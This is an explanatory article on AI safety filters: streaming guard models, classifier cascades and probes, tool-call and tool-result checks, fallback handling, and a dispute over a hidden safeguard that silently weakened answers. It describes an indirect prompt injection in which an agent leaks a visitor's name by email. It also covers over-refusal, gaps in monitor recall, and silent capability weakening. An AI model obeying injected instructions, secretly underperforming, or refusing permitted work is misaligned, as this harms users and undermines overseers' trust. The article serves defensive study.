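A filter that checks text as it is generated sometimes flags a word as unsafe, then reverses that verdict after checking the next word. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model from Alibaba, therefore counts an answer as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe verdicts.

Suppose a filter checks a harmless 500-token answer at every token, and each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging it as unsafe. If one flag is enough to stop the answer, the filter will stop it about 99% of the time. Requiring two flags in a row lowers this to about 5%. The real benefit is smaller, because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text and tend to be wrong together.

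Waiting for the second verdict adds a delay of one interval. That is a hundredth of a second if the filter checks every token, but half a second, or another 50 exposed tokens, if it checks every 50. The rule can prevent the filter from blocking an answer that mentions "overdose" once in a sentence about prevention. It helps little with the report on the bomb page, where a long quotation could produce unsafe verdicts for many tokens in a row.

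#### Predicting where the text is going

Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to find the earliest point at which an answer has become unsafe. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained another filter, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. If an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a filter like Qwen3Guard-Stream may find nothing unsafe yet, but StreamGuard should give it a high score.

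To create StreamGuard's training data, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of every unfinished answer. An existing guard model scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score became the training target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original answer turned out to be harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless.

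The table compares two sizes of StreamGuard with similar versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream on its "strict" setting. The timing columns cover 813 unsafe answers, and the last column covers harmless answers from XSTest.

| Filter | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
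| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Both StreamGuard models missed fewer unsafe answers than the filters they were compared with. The larger model had about the same share of false positives, but the smaller one flagged more harmless answers. A reaction counted as "on time" if it came before the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, so a user watching the stream could already have read nearly all of that sentence.

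Training on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average made the larger StreamGuard react on time in 95.1% of cases, but it also made the filter interrupt more harmless text, raising the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Kavumba and colleagues measured decision times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds for the filters they compared. At 100 tokens a second, a new token appears every 10 milliseconds, so filters this fast could check each token before the next one arrives, and holding text back would add almost no delay. The provider would still have to run a guard model alongside every answer, and the filter would still judge incomplete text. On six collections of answers, the larger StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9%, compared with 83.6% for a version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers.

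StreamGuard's training data also match the hosting example poorly. Every unsafe answer in the data followed an unsafe request, so there were no cases in which a harmless request led an agent to quote a harmful page.

#### A slower second check

Wang and colleagues' filter, FreoStream, adds a reasoning step to a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the fast filter flags a token, a second copy of the filter model, with extra training, summarises how the text is likely to continue, reasons about the whole passage and gives its own verdict. The model writing the answer continues during this check, and the system stops it only if the second verdict is also "unsafe".

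With GPT-4o as the protected model, the original fast filter had an average over-refusal rate of 28.4% on four sets of harmless but sensitive requests. FreoStream reduced it to 7.2%. When the researchers removed the second check, the rate was 28.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from that check. The second check let slightly more jailbreaks succeed (12.5%, compared with 12.0% without it), but this increase was small relative to the drop in false positives.

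Results varied more with DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model. The average rate of wrong refusals fell from 19.4% to 9.4%, but on the hardest set FreoStream still wrongly refused 24.4% of requests. The method also depends on accurately predicting text that has not been generated yet. In the hosting example, the second check might correctly predict that a quotation will end and the report will resume. An attacker could try to exploit this prediction by making harmful text look like the start of a report.

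Wang and colleagues found that producing and checking an answer took about as long as with the fast filter alone. But total time doesn't measure how much text a user could read before the second verdict. The second check can generate up to 1,024 tokens, so an application that shows text immediately may display a long passage before that check finishes. A provider can avoid this by pausing the stream after the first verdict, as OpenAI does in some products.

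### Tool calls

A filter on tool calls runs before the agent acts. On Foundry, it checks the content the agent is about to send to a tool, such as a search query or the text of an email. Microsoft says that if the filter flags the content, the tool does not run and the agent stops until the user sends another message.

In the hosting example, the agent's first tool call contains only a web address, which gives a text filter little to classify. The next call might send the email to the abuse team, which a violence filter could flag because it quotes the page. If the agent has followed the hidden instruction, it also tries to email the visitor's name to the page's owner. That email could contain nothing violent or hateful, so a text filter may block the email the employee wanted and allow the dangerous one.

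Text filters work when the danger is in the words. For example, OpenAI's sample code includes a check named "block_secrets", which reads the text in a tool call. But whether an action is safe often depends on facts outside the text, such as who will receive the email, whether the user has authorised it, and whether anyone can undo it. The command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only copy of its accounts. A filter for personal information might catch the visitor's name, but the report to the abuse team may legitimately include that name.

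OpenAI's advice for agents that do authorised security testing describes a better check. Developers should compare each sensitive call with a written scope, including the target, the action, the caller's identity and the agreed dates. A separate reviewer should receive the exact proposed action, and uncertain or high-risk actions should wait for a person's approval. If the review fails or takes too long, the action should not go ahead. For the hosting company, a simple rule that the agent may email only the abuse team would stop the leak without any judgement about language.

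Human approval can take minutes or days, so the SDK lets an application save a paused task and resume it later. Automatic checks are much faster, but their delays add up in a long task. If an agent on Foundry makes 20 tool calls, with checks on the user's message, before and after each call, and on the final answer, it runs 42 checks. At Microsoft's estimate of 50 to 100 milliseconds each, the checks take 2.1 to 4.2 seconds in total if they run one after another.

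Tool checks often cover only some of an agent's tools. Foundry's are still in preview, and Microsoft says they work only with tools that support them, such as Bing search, SharePoint and browser automation. The tool checks in OpenAI's SDK apply to functions that developers define, but not to hosted tools or to the built-in tools that run shell commands, control a computer or edit files. A deployer who turns on "tool guardrails" could easily assume that they cover these tools too.

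### Tool results

A filter on tool results checks them before the model uses them. In the hosting example, this is the first point where a filter can examine the page. It is also a good place to catch the hidden instruction, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

On Foundry, the filter scans everything the tool returns. Microsoft says that if the filter finds an attack, the agent stops immediately and does not save the content. That protects the visitor's name, but the employee doesn't get a summary. A filter that removed the hidden line and passed on the rest would serve this task better, if it could find the whole attack.

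A violence filter at this position would be worse for the employee, because it would flag the page for the content that the abuse team needs to know about. The hosting company could scan tool results for hidden instructions but not for violence. A company whose agent reads pages aloud to children would want to filter violence. Microsoft recommends fitting guardrails to each agent's purpose instead of applying one default to all agents.

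Filters on the user's message do not automatically cover tool results. In the NeMo toolkit, tool results bypass the input checks, and the application treats them as trusted by default. In NVIDIA's example, "BOMB ME" reached the model this way. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists a separate "execution" check for tool calls and their results, but describes input and output checks as the most common.

In Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces the model's, which can also leave tool calls and their results unchecked. In an example from Microsoft, an agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's message and the final answer, so the platform doesn't scan the tool calls or their results for it. Adding those checks also gives the filter more chances to make mistakes.

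### Messages between agents

Some applications divide a task among several agents. The hosting company might use one agent to read reported pages, another to judge how serious they are, and a third to write to the abuse team. If the first agent copies the hidden instruction into its summary, the third may receive it in a message from a trusted agent.

In OpenAI's SDK, input checks run only for the first agent, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI warns developers not to rely on these checks alone when a manager agent delegates work, and advises them to put a check next to any tool that changes something. A rule attached to an email-sending tool, for example, would apply whichever agent called it. The SDK's tool checks don't cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, even though the SDK presents handoffs to the model as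 tools.

A filter on the messages between agents could catch the hidden instruction earlier, but it would add a check for every message. It may also have less context than a filter at either end of the task. If an agent passes on only a summary that lists the page's threats, the summary looks alarming because the filter can't see the employee's request, which is the best evidence that the threats are quotations. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can help because its check before each model call covers everything the receiving agent's model is about to read, but only if the application has passed on the original request with the summary.

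## Cheap and expensive classifiers in sequence

An agent that makes 20 tool calls may need 42 checks, and a capable guard model is expensive to run that often. Using it for every check is also mostly wasteful, since nearly all traffic is harmless and a much weaker classifier could recognise most of it as such. Developers therefore often use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and sends only the suspicious exchanges to a strong one.

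### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the cheap classifier costs 1% as much to run as the strong one, and it escalates 5% of traffic, meaning that it sends that share on for a second check. Compared with running the strong classifier on everything, the cost is:

Total cost = 1% + 5% × 100% = 6%

Most of the remaining cost comes from escalation. Halving the cheap classifier's cost would save another 0.5 percentage points, while halving the share it escalates would save 2.5 points.

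The cascade is cheaper to run than the expensive classifier alone, but its recall can be lower and is never higher, because it blocks a restricted request only if both classifiers flag it. If the cheap classifier catches 98% of restricted requests, the expensive one catches 95%, and their misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Independence makes little difference here, because recall would be 93% if the two never missed the same request and 95% if the expensive classifier missed everything the cheap one missed.

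False-positive rates multiply in the same way. If the cheap classifier wrongly escalates 5% of harmless requests and the strong one wrongly flags 2% of those, the cascade blocks 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, of harmless requests. But a developer who measured the 2% on ordinary traffic can't assume that it also holds for escalated traffic. Almost any classifier is prone to flag a harmless question about treating nerve agent poisoning, so the two will tend to make the same mistakes. If the cheap classifier escalates every harmless request that the strong one would wrongly flag, the cascade blocks 2% of harmless requests, 20 times as many.

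The table applies the more favourable figures to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are restricted.

| | Restricted | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Escalated by the cheap classifier | 98 | 4,995 | 5,093 |
| Blocked after the second check | 93 | 100 | 193 |

If the first classifier blocked requests by itself, it would stop 4,995 harmless ones. In a cascade, its mistakes mostly just add a little computing time, so the developer can set a low threshold and catch more of the restricted requests. Even so, slightly more than half of the final blocks in this example are wrong, because restricted requests are so rare.

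### Combining the two verdicts

In the cascade above, only the strong classifier's score determines the outcome for an escalated request. A developer can instead combine it with the first classifier's score.

A filter can combine the two classifiers' scores by averaging their logits. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, and probabilities near 0% or 100% become large negative or positive numbers. Suppose a filter blocks requests at a combined score of 50%. If the cheap classifier gives a request 95% and the strong one gives it 30%, the logits are 2.94 and −0.85. Their average is 1.05, which converts back to 74%. The filter therefore blocks a request that the strong classifier would have allowed. If the scores are instead 25% and 60%, the combined score is 41%, and the filter allows a request that the strong classifier would have blocked.

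When the two classifiers' scores are combined, recall is no longer 98% times 95%, because the first classifier can make up for some of the second's misses. The cascade could catch as many as 98% of restricted requests, but no more, because the second classifier never checks requests that the first fails to escalate. The gain depends on whether the two classifiers make different mistakes.

### From two classifiers to an exchange classifier

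Anthropic has described how it developed one such cascade, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. For instance, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

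Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work, reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Each classifier received only part of the exchange, and some harmful answers are hard to recognise without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the user's message, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as it is written, with the message as context. This classifier was the existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, run on the whole exchange without special training. Because Haiku was larger than the old output classifier, filtering took 50% more compute.

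Paid testers then tried to break both systems. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, about half as many per attempt. With so few findings, the difference could be due to chance, and the two systems also protected different Claude models.

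### Replacing the cheap classifier with a probe

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues added a classifier about a third the size of the strong one, which screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. By the formula above, this takes 33% + 10%, or 43%, of the compute the strong classifier would use on all traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer strong classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so the cascade only roughly halved the remaining compute.

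The cheap classifier now accounted for about 77% of the computation, so the researchers turned to a linear probe, which needs less. A linear probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds the results. The model computes those activations anyway while it writes. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

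Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, since half of the examples that contain it are labeled harmful.

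The researchers solved this by weighting each token's error in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's logit at that token. If the logit is −4 in the opening paragraph and 3 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident flag in a harmless answer also gets a large weight, so the probe is penalized heavily for false positives.

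They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not trigger a flag. Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of two unsafe verdicts in a row serves the same purpose.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the filters on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, after setting each filter to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, doing better than the cheap text classifier and almost as well as the strong one. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason to have another filter check an exchange before it is blocked.

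Combining the probe's logit with the strong classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers, whose scores were more similar to each other. The best weights were chosen on the same test data, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### The final system on real traffic

In the final version, the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system computes:

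Final logit = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

The researchers tested this in a shadow deployment, where the filter ran on real traffic and recorded its results without acting on them. During December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The combined score therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic the probe had escalated.

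The table shows how the four systems compared in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

| System | Cost of filtering (first version = 100) | Attempts to break it | Serious weaknesses found | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
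| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the first cascade. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model the size of Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

The improvement in false positives is less certain. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The final system also flagged slightly more than the two systems just before it.

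Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so by either definition the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. That rate is low, but it may not hold for a filter on a more common subject, because few people ask Claude about anything close to chemical or nuclear weapons.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first version's rate.

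### Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter

Cybersecurity comes up more often, since it overlaps with ordinary programming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes a filter modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, and whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the language model are combined to determine whether to block the conversation.

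Anthropic trained the filter on examples of forbidden security work and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because those make widespread abuse possible.

Unlike the weapons probe, which detects harm, this probe detects a subject. It will seldom escalate anything for most users, but it may escalate nearly every exchange for someone who patches security flaws all day. The cascade would then give that person almost no protection from the strong classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example, their false-positive rate would be close to 2% instead of 0.1%. Combining the verdicts could make this worse if the probe's score rises with how technical a request is rather than how dangerous it is. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't check.

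Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it did not allow at Fable 5's launch. The filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. In Anthropic's own test, the filter caught all or nearly all harmful cybersecurity requests, but it still blocks more harmless defensive work than the filter on Claude Opus 5.

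For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic took its examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had selected. Such a sample contains few of the harmful requests that the probes miss. In a cascade, those misses are the most important to measure, because the requests never reach the strong classifier, so it can't correct the error.

### OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor that covers all conversations with the three GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026, Sol, Terra and Luna. A fast topical classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a guard model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, determines which kind of threat the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

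Sol and Terra have more than one topical classifier, some of which read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them escalates the message. This raises the first stage's recall. If two classifiers each miss 5% of relevant messages, and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of relevant messages get past both. Escalating on any flag also sends more messages to the safety reasoner.

For higher-risk uses, Sol and Terra have a further safeguard that runs while the model is writing. Activation classifiers, which do the same job as Anthropic's probe, monitor for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. If they detect any, the system pauses the stream while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful, then either resumes the stream or blocks the answer. If the activation classifiers raise a false alarm and the second check correctly clears the content, the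 user has only a short wait.

OpenAI tested the two-stage monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and artificial examples of rarer behaviour. The card gives six recall figures.

| | Overall | Prompt | Generation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

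The monitor missed about one in 20 of the biology examples and almost one in five of the cybersecurity examples. Recall on ordinary misuse may well be higher, since OpenAI chose hard cases. The card gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much harmless work OpenAI blocks to achieve this recall.

OpenAI does not define "overall", but the figures suggest that it counts an example as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the model's output. If misses on the two were independent, overall recall would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, apparently because the monitor misses many of the same conversations on both checks. The shortfall is larger for cybersecurity, where checking the prompt as well as the output adds less than one percentage point.

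A recall of 80% may be good enough if an attack takes many steps. OpenAI argues that serious misuse in cybersecurity requires dozens or hundreds of turns, so an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each harmful turn, an attacker would have about one chance in 3,600 of getting five in a row through. But the turns are not independent, because whatever gets one request past a filter will often work on the next. OpenAI accepts this, so it concentrates on attacks that work across many different requests.

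Long tasks also give a filter more chances to interrupt harmless work. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check, an agent that goes through 200 independent checks has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. As with attacks, mistakes will cluster in practice, so some agents will run into many blocks and most will run into none.

Outside testers still found ways past such systems. The UK AI Security Institute got past the GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round of its pre-launch cybersecurity tests.

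### Changes for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the activation classifiers, topical classifiers and safety reasoner in almost the same words as before. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

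Much of the change was in the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra also refuses a wider range of requests, and the monitors use more context to catch misuse spread over several conversations.

OpenAI also added a monitor for misalignment, meaning cases where the agent does something the user did not ask for. The monitor reads the conversation, the model's written reasoning and its actions, and looks for signs such as an unauthorised transfer of sensitive data. In the web-hosting example, a monitor like this could detect that the email to the page's owner was not part of the task.

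The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action, so the email might already have been sent before the monitor reacts. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to Astra. The monitor doesn't run on OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, and for some requests through the newer Responses interface, it can send an alert but can't pause the task.

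OpenAI expects Astra's extra checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

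## What happens after a flag, and what users experience

A classifier's flag has no effect until the provider attaches a response to it. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a security hole in their own online shop, and a cybersecurity filter flags the request. The provider could respond in any of six ways.

| Response | What the programmer gets | Can they tell what happened? |
|---|---|---|
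| Block with a fixed message | A stock apology | They know the request failed, but not why |
| Block with a reason | A notice that the request looked like hacking | Yes, in outline |
| Partial answer | General advice on securing shops, or a fix that breaks off half-way | Not always |
| Fallback | A full answer from another model | Only if there is a notice |
| Silent weakening | A deliberately worse fix from the same model | No |
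| Human review | Nothing until a person has decided | Yes, if the task waits for the decision |

Because a classifier can cut an answer short but can't write a safer one, a model has to write any general advice the provider wants to give the programmer. Useful partial answers therefore depend mostly on the model's training.

Human review can also happen afterwards, when it is too late to help the user whose request was flagged. Anthropic logs every time its staff look at stored Fable 5 traffic, and it uses the traffic to find false positives as well as attacks, which may improve the filter later.

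Anthropic sends requests flagged by Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters to Opus 4.8 because it considers an answer from that model "a far better experience than an outright refusal". This is plausible for a simple security hole, which the older model can probably fix just as well. Users lose more on the hard problems that made them choose Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 may decline the request too.

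### What a deployer's code must handle

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that handled it. The Messages API, the standard interface programmers use to send Claude a conversation, blocks flagged requests by default. According to Anthropic's system card, some other Claude interfaces always fall back to another model, and deployers can't change this.

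According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the API responds to a flagged request with the standard HTTP success code, a stop reason of "refusal", and usually a category and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The five categories are cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy.

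The model's own refusals have the same stop reason as blocks by a classifier. Anthropic says the category shows which classifier blocked the request. But the category can be empty, and then a deployer may not be able to tell whether a classifier or the model declined.

Developers who build agents can accidentally trigger the reasoning category. Many agents require the model to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad before it acts, and the filter may flag this as an attempt to copy the model's private reasoning. The wording that triggers the flag can be in a tool's description, which the user never sees. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the deployer has to rewrite the prompt.

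When a filter blocks a request before any output, Anthropic still charges for it if the category is biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction, but not if it is cybersecurity. The charge is meant to discourage people from testing the filters on a large scale. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology block of this kind on a 200,000-token conversation costs $2, before any discount for stored text.

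#### Automatic fallback

Deployers can turn on automatic fallback by adding a setting to each request. If the setting is "default", Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the category of the flag. A deployer can instead list up to three models, which the API tries in order. A company that has tested its agent on particular models may prefer this, so that the agent can't fall back to an untested one. Only a classifier's block triggers the fallback, so the deployer's code still has to handle overloads and server errors.

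The setting does not work on every platform. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, Inspect, warns that Inspect ignores its fallback option when Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic also offers code that runs inside the deployer's application and retries blocked requests on any platform.

A flag can arrive after the model has started its answer. If there is no fallback model, Anthropic tells developers to discard any text they have received. If there is one and the answer is streamed, the fallback model continues from the text so far, so the user may read a report that one model began and another finished. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts from the beginning.

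In a streamed answer, the fallback model receives the first model's text but not its tool calls. An application that runs tool calls as soon as they appear could send an email just before the flag. The fallback model would have no record of the email and might send it again.

One flag can also affect later answers in the same conversation. An agent normally resends the whole conversation with each request, including the passage that caused the flag, so the original model's filter would probably flag the later requests too. After a fallback, the API therefore sends them straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If the flag was a false positive, the agent may do an hour's work on a weaker model. These later answers don't contain the marker that normally shows where one model took over from another, so the deployer has to check the model's name in each response.

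### How one block can stop several agents

Suppose a company asks a lead agent to update an old web application. It starts four subagents, which are separate model conversations with narrower tasks. One reads the security notices for each component, one changes the code, one runs the tests and one writes a report. The company has turned on fallback for the lead agent. One of these notices describes how attackers exploit an old component, and the filter flags the subagent reading it.

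Anthropic's fallback setting does not apply to model calls made from inside a tool. If the lead agent starts its subagents through a tool, the subagent that reads the notices gets a refusal with no text. A program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal, because the response has a success status code. The lead agent may then wait for a result that never comes, which also holds up the other three subagents.

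It could also take the empty result to mean there are no known security problems. The job would then finish with the vulnerable component still in place and the application reported as safe. That is worse than a job that stops, because nobody would have a reason to check.

If the code does detect the refusal, it may send the same request to Fable 5 again, which usually produces another refusal. If the company allows three retries for the whole job, one subagent can use up all three, and the job will stop the next time a subagent meets a block or even a brief server error. Anthropic therefore advises developers to set a retry limit for each request instead of one for the whole session.

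Turning on fallback for every subagent solves most of these problems but can create another. If the lead agent copies the alarming notice into its instructions for 20 subagents, the filter may flag all 20, and their requests will all fall back to Opus at once. If those requests exceed the company's rate limit for Opus, the API returns the original refusals, along with the name of a model to use for a retry.

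Anthropic lists these failures as common pitfalls, though it doesn't say how often they occur. It recommends setting fallback on every request, including retries and background jobs, and checking the stop reason instead of looking for text. It also recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately, and raising an alert when refusals far outnumber fallback answers. Otherwise a company's error monitoring can show no errors while its agents get nothing done. Bulk jobs need the same care because Anthropic's batch interface labels a refused item "succeeded".

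### The dispute over a hidden safeguard

A careful deployer can detect all of these blocks and fallbacks. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model also had a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building systems to prepare training data, coordinating training across many computers, or designing AI chips.

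Anthropic wrote on page 13 of the system card that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. The card no longer contains this passage, but the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert quotes it at length in his Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

The passage named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With any of these methods, the user would receive an answer from Fable 5 that seemed normal but was worse than the model could have given.

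*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had therefore publicly disclosed the safeguard, but it didn't intend to tell the users whose answers it weakened.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic included a safeguard in this area because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good protections. In the system card, Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

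Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement from its account for developers, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

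If a notice appears whenever the filter flags a request, a rival laboratory that wants help training a large model can reword its request until the notice disappears, and so learn what the filter flags. To withstand this, the filter has to cover many similar requests, including a student's question about training a small model. Without a notice, the laboratory gets less feedback, so Anthropic can use a narrower filter that doesn't cover the student's question.

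The argument has some force, but a rival laboratory could still get some feedback by running the code and measuring training speed, or by comparing the answer with one from another company's model. The student is less likely to have the money or experience to do either, and more likely to accept a bad answer. Hidden weakening may therefore work best on people like the student, whom Anthropic has the least reason to stop.

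#### The critics' case

Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned AI". He could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work of building models. He also feared that the practice might lead, for example, to a model that secretly interferes with a workplace because it judges the work unsafe, though he said Anthropic had not done this.

Lambert also thought Anthropic was being inconsistent. Its cybersecurity and biology filters notified users, and he considered them within the company's rights, although he expected them to be frustrating. He asked why there was no similar classifier for AI research.

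Hidden weakening also affects users whose requests aren't weakened. Only three requests in 10,000 are, but anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning can't rule out that Anthropic made it worse on purpose. This is a serious problem for researchers, because a benchmark of a secretly weakened model doesn't measure what the model can do. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that the restrictions would hinder academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research.

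Other critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was hidden. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering others who tried. He thought this would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also slow research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, because that research increasingly relies on AI.

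#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said in a statement to WIRED, and it apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason. The company told developers that they "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the categories with low volumes of false positives, which is why it charges for those blocks. But the volume could be low even if most of the flags are wrong, because few people may ask about training frontier models.

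The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed it but said dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. Lambert added a note to his essay that praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. In November, Anthropic still had to deny accusations that Claude was sabotaging machine learning work.

Whether Anthropic should restrict this kind of work at all depends on how much danger other developers' models would really add.

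### How people react to refusals

The controlled experiments below tested how people react to model refusals written in advance, not to a filter's blocks or fallbacks.

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant put eight questions to chatbots after reading a harmless or malicious motive for asking, and rated each answer on scales from 1 to 7. The questions looked innocent. One was "How do vaccines work?", so some refusals resembled Fable 5's blocks on everyday biology.

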